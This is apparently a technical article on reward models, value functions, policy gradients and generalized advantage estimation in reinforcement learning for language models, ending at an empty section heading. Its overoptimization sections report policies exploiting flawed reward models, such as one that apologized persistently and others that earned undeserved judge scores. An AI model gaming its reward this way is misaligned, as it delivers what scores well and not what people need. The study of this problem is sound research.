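# Reward Models and Learned Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks

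## Rewards, returns and policies: the background

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system so that actions with high reward become more likely. For decades researchers applied the method mainly to games and control problems. Since about 2019 they have also applied it to large language models, which are neural networks that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

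This training often uses two learned functions. A *reward model* scores what the system has produced. A *learned value function* predicts how much more reward the system will collect if it keeps behaving as it does now. They are easy to confuse because both are usually neural networks that take in text and output a number, and one can even begin as a copy of the other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI initialized the value function for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, from the reward model. Some training methods omit one or both functions.

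### States, actions and returns

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The *state* $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, here the room temperature. The *action* $a_t$ is the choice made in that state, here whether to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* $r_t$ is the number that follows, 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. One example is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. When the policy is a neural network, $\theta$ stands for its weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy those weights produce. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end.

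The next reward alone is a poor guide to action. Turning the heater on in a cold room earns 0 now and a string of 1s later. The quantity to maximize is the *return*, the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

The *discount* $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.729. In a task with no natural end, discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite. A language model's answer does end, and Lambert reports that virtually all implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) set $\gamma = 1$, because the reward is for the whole answer and nothing justifies weighting tokens by their position. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015)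 also notes that $\gamma < 1$ biases the policy's updates, however accurate the value function is. The formulas below take $\gamma = 1$.

### Reward models, values and advantages

Here $x$ is the input (a prompt, an instruction, a goal or a starting state), $y$ is the output and $R(x, y)$ is the true reward. A reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$ is a learned function used in place of $R$ when nobody can write $R$ down. Developers usually train it on human comparisons between outputs. If a program can check the output, by running tests or matching a known answer, developers can use that program, called a *verifier*, instead of a reward model.

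The other three quantities are all expected returns, or differences between them:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid a_t = a,\ s_t = s],$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when policy $\pi$ chooses every action. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the next action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses every action after that. The *advantage* $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is how much better $a$ is than the policy's average in that state. Since $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, the advantages in any state average to zero under the same weighting. An action with a positive advantage can still have a low expected return, because the advantage only compares it with that average. If all the actions in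 a state are equally bad, their advantages are all zero.

The superscript $\pi$ shows that a value function depends on the policy. $R$ has no superscript because the reward function does not. At 65°F the thermostat's reward is 0 under every policy, but the value of 65°F is high under a policy that turns the heater on and 0 under one that leaves it off while the room cools. A value function forecasts how well one particular policy will do by the standard the reward function sets. If the policy changes, the old forecast goes out of date, even if the reward function stays the same.

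### One action or many

We can describe a language model's answer in these terms in two ways. The first treats the whole answer as a single action, so the episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward. Statisticians call this a *contextual bandit*. The prompt is the context, and "bandit" refers to a slot machine, which gives one payout per pull. The second treats every token as an action. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) sets out this version in full, with each token extending the state and the only reward coming with the token that marks the end of the answer.

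| | Contextual bandit | Token by token |
|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt $x$ | the prompt and the tokens so far, $(x, y_{<t})$ |
| Action | the whole answer $y$ | the next token $y_t$ |
| Reward | $R(x,y)$ at once | 0 until the last token, then $R(x,y)$ |
| Next state | none | the old state with $y_t$ appended |
| Action value $Q$ | $R(x,y)$ itself | the average of $R(x,y)$ over the ways the policy might finish |

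Both descriptions give an answer the same return, so they define the same training goal. They differ in the last row. In the bandit description, the action value of an answer is its reward, so a perfect reward model would also be a perfect $Q$ function. In the token-by-token description, $R$ and $Q$ are equal only at the final token. Before that, there is no complete answer for $R$ to score, and $Q$ depends on how the policy is likely to continue.

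In practice, developers mix the bandit and token-by-token descriptions. OpenAI's researchers called InstructGPT's training environment a bandit, yet they trained with a value function. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out that standard RLHF has this mismatch, since developers learn the reward as if the whole answer were one action, then learn values and update the policy token by token.

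Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue for dropping the token-level description because partial answers have no true reward, so modelling them as states adds complexity for little gain. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the bandit description is appealing mainly because it removes the need to explore how the environment behaves, since appending a token to a text has only one possible result. That reason weakens once the model uses tools. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the model's outputs alternate with replies from an environment, and one reward arrives when the whole interaction stops. The model can't determine those replies by writing its next token, and a single "action" would have to span all of them.

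### Two prompts

For example, a policy might solve an easy prompt 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, with a verifier giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a prompt is then the policy's chance of success, so $V = 0.9$ for the easy prompt and $V = 0.1$ for the hard one. A right answer has an advantage of $+0.1$ on the easy prompt and $+0.9$ on the hard one, while a wrong answer has an advantage of $-0.9$ on the easy prompt and $-0.1$ on the hard one. Both right answers receive the same reward, but the one to the hard prompt exceeds the policy's average by nine times as much.

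For the hard prompt, we can treat the opening of an answer as one action and the rest as another. We assume that the policy finds a good opening 20% of the time, and that it then reaches a right answer half the time. It never succeeds from a bad opening.

| Opening | Probability | Reward on the spot | $Q$ | $V$ of the prompt | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
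| Bad | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Weighting each opening's $Q$ by its probability confirms the value of the prompt: $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.1$. The immediate reward is 0 for both openings, so it can't distinguish them, whereas $Q$ is 0.5 for one and 0 for the other.

Half of the good openings still lead to a wrong answer. If training scores only the whole answer, every part of such an answer gets $-0.1$, including the good opening. With exact values for the partial answer, the opening gets $+0.4$ and the failed continuation gets $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. These add up to $-0.1$, but only the continuation is penalized. The whole-answer signal is still correct on average, because a good opening gets $+0.9$ half the time and $-0.1$ the other half, which averages $+0.4$. However, estimating that average takes more samples.

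The example also shows how values change when the policy improves. If the policy learned to finish nine out of ten good openings correctly, $Q$ for a good opening would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and $V$ for the prompt from 0.1 to 0.18, with the same verifier.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

Training aims to raise the average reward over prompts drawn from a set $\mathcal{D}$ and answers drawn from the policy:

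$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\Big].$$

To improve the policy, an algorithm needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $J$ fastest. The sum runs over every possible answer to a prompt, which is far too many terms to compute. The way round this is the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient back into an average over sampled answers:

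$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

This is the *policy gradient*. Moving the parameters in the direction of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, known as the score, makes answer $y$ more likely, and the reward scales the step. The formula contains no derivative of $R$, so the reward can come from a reward model, a unit test or a human rating. For a language model, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, which the network already computes.

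An estimate from a few samples is noisy, and the usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b(x)$ from the reward. It may look as if this would change what the policy learns. On average it doesn't, provided that $b$ does not depend on the sampled answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[b(x) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = b(x) \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

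The probabilities always sum to 1, so pushing all of them up equally is impossible, and a term that tries to do so cancels. The same argument works at each token with a baseline $b(s_t)$. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, also use it to strike out rewards that came before an action, which the action cannot have caused. With $V^\pi(s_t)$ as the baseline, what remains is the advantage:

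$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Han and Hu allow the baseline to be random and to depend on the prompt or on other answers to it, but given the prompt, it must be independent of the answer whose reward it offsets. The proof also requires the answers to come from the policy being trained. In practice, they often come from a slightly older copy, and the algorithm reweights them to compensate. Han and Hu show that if the algorithm also caps those weights to keep them stable, the cancellation fails and adding a constant to every reward can change the update.

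The proof also does not show that subtracting a baseline reduces noise. Suppose a single weight $\theta$ sets the chance $p$ of a right answer through the logistic function, so that the score is $1-p$ for a right answer and $-p$ for a wrong one. On the hard prompt, the average update is 0.09 with or without the baseline $V = 0.1$, and the baseline lowers the standard deviation from 0.27 to 0.24. On the easy prompt, the average is also 0.09 in both cases, but subtracting $V = 0.9$ raises the standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.24. Lambert lists the advantage as the weight with the lowest possible variance. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but this toy case shows that it does not always hold.

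### The training loop

The classic setup for RLHF is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Shen and colleagues lay out as four networks: the policy, the reward model, a *critic* (a value network) and a reference model, which is a copy of an earlier model. Only the policy and the critic are trained, while the other two stay frozen. In each round the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the finished answers, and the critic estimates the value of every partial answer. The algorithm combines these scores and values into advantages. It then updates the policy along the policy gradient, with a limit on the size of the change, and fits the critic to the returns. After several passes over the batch, it collects a new one. The policy also receives a small penalty at each token for drifting from the reference model, so in this setup the rewards before the last token are not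 exactly zero. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

### Rewards that depend on the input

The input $x$ in $R(x, y)$ can matter in two ways. First, it can set the *goal*, so that the same output earns different rewards for different inputs. For example, "Paris" is the right answer when the question asks for the capital of France, but not when it asks for the capital of Italy. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) treats a prompt's reference answer or grading rubric as the information that defines its reward, and gives it to the critic during training but not to the policy.

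The input can also affect the task's *difficulty*. In the two-prompt example, the verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer to either prompt, but the policy averages 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. This difference appears in $V$ but not in $R$. It depends on both the prompt and the policy, since the hard prompt would be easy for a stronger policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) observes that answers to the same prompt share its difficulty, whereas a critic has to estimate it and can be wrong.

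In most training sets for language models, both the goal and the difficulty vary, because each prompt has its own answer key and success rate. If an estimate of difficulty is used only as a baseline, errors in it may make the updates noisier but don't change their average, by the proof above. An error in the goal makes $R$ itself wrong, and training on more samples then only improves the policy at the wrong task.

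## What a reward model's score means

A verifier's score of 1 means that the answer passed. A reward model's score is harder to interpret because the model is usually trained on choices rather than scores. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The model learns from these choices to give each answer a score, and the training method determines which scores can be meaningfully compared.

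### From choices to scores

The standard method uses a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Lambert derives the training loss by writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, and then dividing through by $e^{r_i}$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

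Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Maximum likelihood selects the weights $\phi$ that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the loss:

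$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

The slope of this loss with respect to the lead is $\sigma(\text{lead}) - 1$. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by 3 points has a slope of −0.05 and barely changes the weights, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by 3 points has a slope of −0.95 and changes them much more.

The reward model is a language model with a small linear layer added. It processes the prompt and the answer, and the linear layer converts the internal vector at the last token into one number, the score. The last token is used because the model processes text from left to right, so only that token's vector can reflect the whole answer. Lambert reports that developers usually train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives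 up to 36 pairs. The developers kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch because the pairs overlap heavily and shuffling them through the dataset led to overfitting.

### The offset that comparisons cannot fix

Suppose we add some amount $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$, with a different amount for each prompt. The loss does not change:

$$[r(x,y_w) + c(x)] - [r(x,y_l) + c(x)] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

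*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition that holds for any function $c$. The two reward models below are identical except that model B adds 10 to the score of every answer to the hard prompt.

| Prompt | Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | right | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Easy | wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard | right | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| Hard | wrong | −1.2 | 8.8 |

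In both models, the right answer to each prompt scores 1.5 points higher than the wrong one, so both predict that annotators will prefer it 82% of the time, and both have a loss of 0.20 per pair when they do. Yet in model B, a wrong answer to the hard prompt scores 6.8 points higher than a right answer to the easy one. Neither model is more correct than the other, so no number of further comparisons of the same kind would show that one is better.

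A real reward model uses one network for all prompts, so its offsets depend on the network's starting weights and how it generalizes, rather than being random. They may look sensible, but no comparison has tested them. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about whole domains: if annotators compare code only with code, the data don't show how a score for code compares with a score for anything else.

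For the same reason, a score is not the probability that an answer is right. The sigmoid of the score, $\sigma(r(x,y))$, is the chance that $y$ would beat an answer to the same prompt with a score of 0, and $c(x)$ determines how good that answer is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for anyone who needs the probability of being right, for example to decide which questions to send to a stronger model.

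The offset does little harm in policy training. It depends only on the prompt, so it acts as a baseline and cancels on average. GRPO removes it exactly by subtracting the group's average score, whereas a critic has to learn it. The offset also doesn't affect which of several answers to one prompt scores highest. DPO relies on a similar cancellation to avoid needing a separate reward model. The offset causes problems when someone compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping every answer above a fixed threshold as training data. One remedy is to subtract the average score of a fixed policy's answers to the same prompt, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) does when it reports gains. The resulting scores can be compared across prompts, but only as improvements over that policy.

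### Scores that can be compared across prompts

A verifier's output has no free offset. If a verifier returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, adding 10 to its outputs on some prompts would make those outputs wrong.

A learned model can have the same property if it trains on absolute labels. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from answers that each carry their own label, $z = 1$ for right or $z = 0$ for wrong. The loss for an answer with predicted probability $p$ is

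$$-\big[z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\big], \qquad p = \sigma(\text{score}).$$

Suppose such a model gives a right answer $p = 0.8$ and a wrong answer $p = 0.2$, for a total loss of 0.45. Adding 2 to both scores raises the probabilities to 0.97 and 0.65. The loss for the right answer falls, but the loss for the wrong one rises by much more, and the total reaches 1.08. The labels therefore fix the offset, and $p = 0.8$ is meant to be the same chance of being right on every prompt. How accurate these probabilities are on new prompts has to be tested.

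The meaning of a score depends here on the loss rather than on what the labels describe. Lambert notes that some papers pair one correct answer with one incorrect answer and train on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. This still produces a Bradley-Terry model, with a free offset for each prompt, even though every label came from an answer key.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists language models acting as judges as a third source of reward, beside learned models and rules. Such a judge often uses a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. That share always lies between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.7 does not indicate equally good answers on a lenient rubric and a strict one.

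### What else comparisons leave open

The offset is one of a larger family of ambiguities. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked which reward functions would remain possible after unlimited data. In their setting, each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ has a reward $R(s,a,s')$. Judges compare complete runs from a starting state, and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known noise level. The paper proves that such comparisons determine $R$ except for two kinds of change.

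The first is *potential shaping*, which replaces the reward with $R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of the run. The added terms cancel in pairs along a run, so the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The theorem requires $\Phi$ to have the same value at every starting state because the judges also compare runs with different starts. Annotators of language models normally compare answers to a single prompt, so in that case $\Phi$ can differ from prompt to prompt, and $-\Phi(x)$ is the offset $c(x)$.

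Shaping can also move reward from one part of an answer to another. On the hard prompt of the earlier example, a good opening originally earns 0 and a right ending earns 1. If $\Phi$ is 0.5 after a good opening and 0 elsewhere, the good opening earns 0.5, and the ending after it earns 0.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong. The totals are still 1 and 0, so comparisons of finished answers can't distinguish the shaped rewards from the original ones. This matters for a network that scores individual steps, but not for a reward model that gives one score per finished answer.

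The second kind of change assigns any reward at all to moves that no run can reach. With unlimited data, this matters little. But in practice, annotators see only a few answers per prompt, so the scores of all other answers depend on how the network generalizes.

Noise in the judgments helps reveal how much better one answer is than another. If annotators prefer A to B 95% of the time and B to C 55% of the time, these rates imply that the first gap is larger. Judges who never erred would reveal only the order, and multiplying every reward by a positive constant would fit their choices equally well. The order alone is often not enough for training, which maximizes average reward. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and the worst 0. A policy should always give the middle answer, rather than give the best and the worst half the time each, only if the middle answer is worth more than 0.5. With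 real annotators, the noise level is unknown, so the data cannot separate large differences in quality from consistent judging.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so a developer who wants only the best policy for a fixed task can ignore it. Ambiguity in the scores of answers that annotators never saw is more serious, because training moves the policy toward such answers.

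### Optimizing against a frozen model

As Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a policy's outputs move further from the reward model's data during training, so the reward model has to extrapolate. If it overrates a kind of answer, the policy gradient makes that kind more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy apologized persistently until training collapsed.

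An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the error can go unnoticed at first. A prompt has three possible answers with true acceptability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting policy $\pi_0$ gives them with probability 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The reward $r$ is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that only the third answer has, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ for moving away from $\pi_0$ leads to a policy proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, so a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimization.

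| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\lambda = 0.02$ | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimization mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first, which is an improvement, but strong optimization moves it to the third. The reward rises throughout, so the shift to the third answer can't be detected from the reward alone.

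Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this pattern carefully. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this "gold" model and used them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then tracked the gold score while optimizing against the proxies with PPO and with best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

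They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the initial one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$ the score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and then falls. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores. A penalty on KL worked much like stopping early: it did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

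Random errors alone would not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. A constant error would not explain the fall either, because a proxy that adds the same amount to every answer still ranks them perfectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that the gold score need not rise and then fall when the proxy is imperfect. The fall comes from errors that favour particular answers, when optimization can make those answers common.

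#### Newer measurements

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much more optimization extra preference data would allow, but Aouad and colleagues propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the square root.

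The theory treats the task as picking the best of many random draws. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the average. The KL budget should therefore grow with $\log M$, so ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units of KL. The experiments selected and reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. They also increased $M$ by adding prompts, so they can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

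In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GRPO, using a cheap language-model judge with medical rubrics instead of a trained reward model. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another developer graded the same answers on a benchmark outside the training data. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A constant bias in either judge could not make the scores diverge, although the stronger judge may also make errors.

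Removing a random half of the criteria from the reward at each step reduced the late decline. Over steps 400 to 600, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 2 points higher on the medical benchmark and 7 points higher on the science one. Its scores still declined after their peak, but no criterion counted toward the reward at every step.

Better judges reduce the problem but don't solve it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges that reason before scoring produced better policies than judges that don't. Yet with enough training, a policy with 8 billion parameters learned patterns that got undeservedly high scores from much stronger models. Another approach is to keep retraining the reward model on new answers from the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization decreased with each round of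 retraining, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

### Accurate but slow to teach

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on the model's scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identified one reason, which is that the policy gradient depends on the gaps between scores, while accuracy measures only their order.

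In the earlier single-weight example, scores of 1 for right and 0 for wrong gave an average update of 0.09 on the hard prompt. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 rank the answers just as accurately, but the update is 0.0018, fifty times smaller. If every gap were this small, a higher learning rate would compensate. But if the same reward model gave widely spaced scores on other prompts, the higher rate would make the updates on those prompts too large.

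Razin and colleagues define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores over answers drawn from the policy. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the average reward variance to the power $-1/3$. A thousandfold drop in average reward variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

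To test this, they trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, using an existing reward model as the true reward. The pairs used to train the reward models came from the policy's own answers, an existing dataset, or a mixture of the two. They also built a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

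| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and overall accuracy. But in longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner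 when training used the learned models, and it sometimes fell.

Variance alone is not a reliable guide either. Among four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but, because it was inaccurate, not the largest rise in the true reward. Variance also depends on the policy. If a reward model separates only answers that the policy almost never gives, it provides almost no gradient, though another policy may learn quickly from the same model. For best-of-$n$, the size of the gaps between scores does not matter, and perfect accuracy is enough.

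### What the score leaves out

A reward model's score does not depend on the policy, so a single score contains no information about how likely the policy is to succeed. Averaging a verifier's scores over many sampled answers gives the policy's success rate, but a Bradley-Terry model's average also includes the prompt's offset. For the policy that solves the easy prompt 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, model A from the table of offsets gives average scores of 1.85 and −1.05, so the easy prompt looks easier. Model B gives 1.85 and 8.95, so the hard prompt looks easier by 7.1 points, even though both models fit every preference equally well. The policy's chance of success has to be estimated from another source, such as a record of which of its attempts succeeded.

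## What a learned value function predicts, and how accurately

PPO trains the critic on the policy's own attempts. The critic is usually a copy of a language model in which the layer that predicts the next token is replaced with one that outputs a single number. At every token of an answer, the critic estimates the policy's expected return, which is the chance of success when a verifier gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

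### Keeping up with the policy

A critic predicts the reward that one particular policy will earn, so even an exact critic becomes inaccurate when that policy improves. It therefore has to be trained for as long as the policy is. Qi and colleagues give the critic a learning rate ten times the policy's. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) keeps recent answers in a buffer and trains the critic on each one about twice before discarding it. Using slightly old answers harms a critic's training less than a policy's, but training on answers from a much older policy would make the critic's predictions wrong for the current one.

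### Two training targets

Developers usually train the critic by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and a target. The *Monte Carlo* target is the full observed return. The policy finishes its answer, the verifier scores it, and that score becomes the target at every token. The *bootstrapped* target is the next reward plus the critic's own prediction for the next state, $r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1})$. The table gives both targets for the hard prompt's value, treating the opening as one action and assuming the critic's prediction after the opening is exact.

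| What the policy writes | Probability | Monte Carlo target | Bootstrapped target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good opening, right answer | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Good opening, wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad opening, wrong answer | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Both targets average 0.1, the correct value. The bootstrapped target varies less because it doesn't depend on how the answer happens to end.

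The bootstrapped target is inaccurate when the critic is out of date. Once the policy finishes 90% of good openings, the Monte Carlo target averages 0.18, which is correct, but the bootstrapped target still averages $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ until the critic's prediction for a good opening rises above 0.5. This delay is short with only two actions, but in an answer of several thousand tokens, a correction has to pass back through several thousand predictions.

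### Generalized advantage estimation

The same choice arises when the algorithm estimates advantages for the policy. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) provides a range of options between the two extremes. Its building block is the residual

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is the change in the forecast after one more action, plus any reward for that action. Adding $k$ residuals gives an estimate that uses $k$ observed rewards and then one prediction:

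$$\hat{A}^{(k)}_t = \delta_t + \dots + \delta_{t+k-1} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

The values in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. GAE averages these estimates, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each extra step:

$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\big(\hat{A}^{(1)}_t + \lambda \hat{A}^{(2)}_t + \lambda^2 \hat{A}^{(3)}_t + \dots\big).$$

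The residual $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate that looks more than $l$ steps ahead, so its total weight is $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots) = \lambda^l$. This gives the formula that implementations use:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The sum stops at the answer's last token. In Wei and colleagues' version for finite episodes, the estimate that runs to the end of the episode receives all the remaining weight.

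On the hard prompt, the estimated advantage of the opening is $\delta_1 + \lambda\delta_2$. With exact values, $\delta_1$ is the good opening's true advantage of 0.4, and $\delta_2$ is 0.5 for a right ending and $-0.5$ for a wrong one. The last column of the table shows the average difference between the estimated advantages of a good and a bad opening under the out-of-date critic, which predicts 0.5 after a good opening when the true value is 0.9. This difference determines how strongly training favours the good opening.

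| $\lambda$ | Good opening, right ending | Good opening, wrong ending | Standard deviation | Good minus bad opening, out-of-date critic (true value 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A low $\lambda$ reduces noise but makes the update depend on the critic's accuracy. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* explains that the average update is correct at $\lambda = 1$ however bad the critic is, while at $\lambda < 1$ it is biased only when the critic is wrong. Larger batches reduce the noise but not the bias.

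### Separate lambdas, and longer answers

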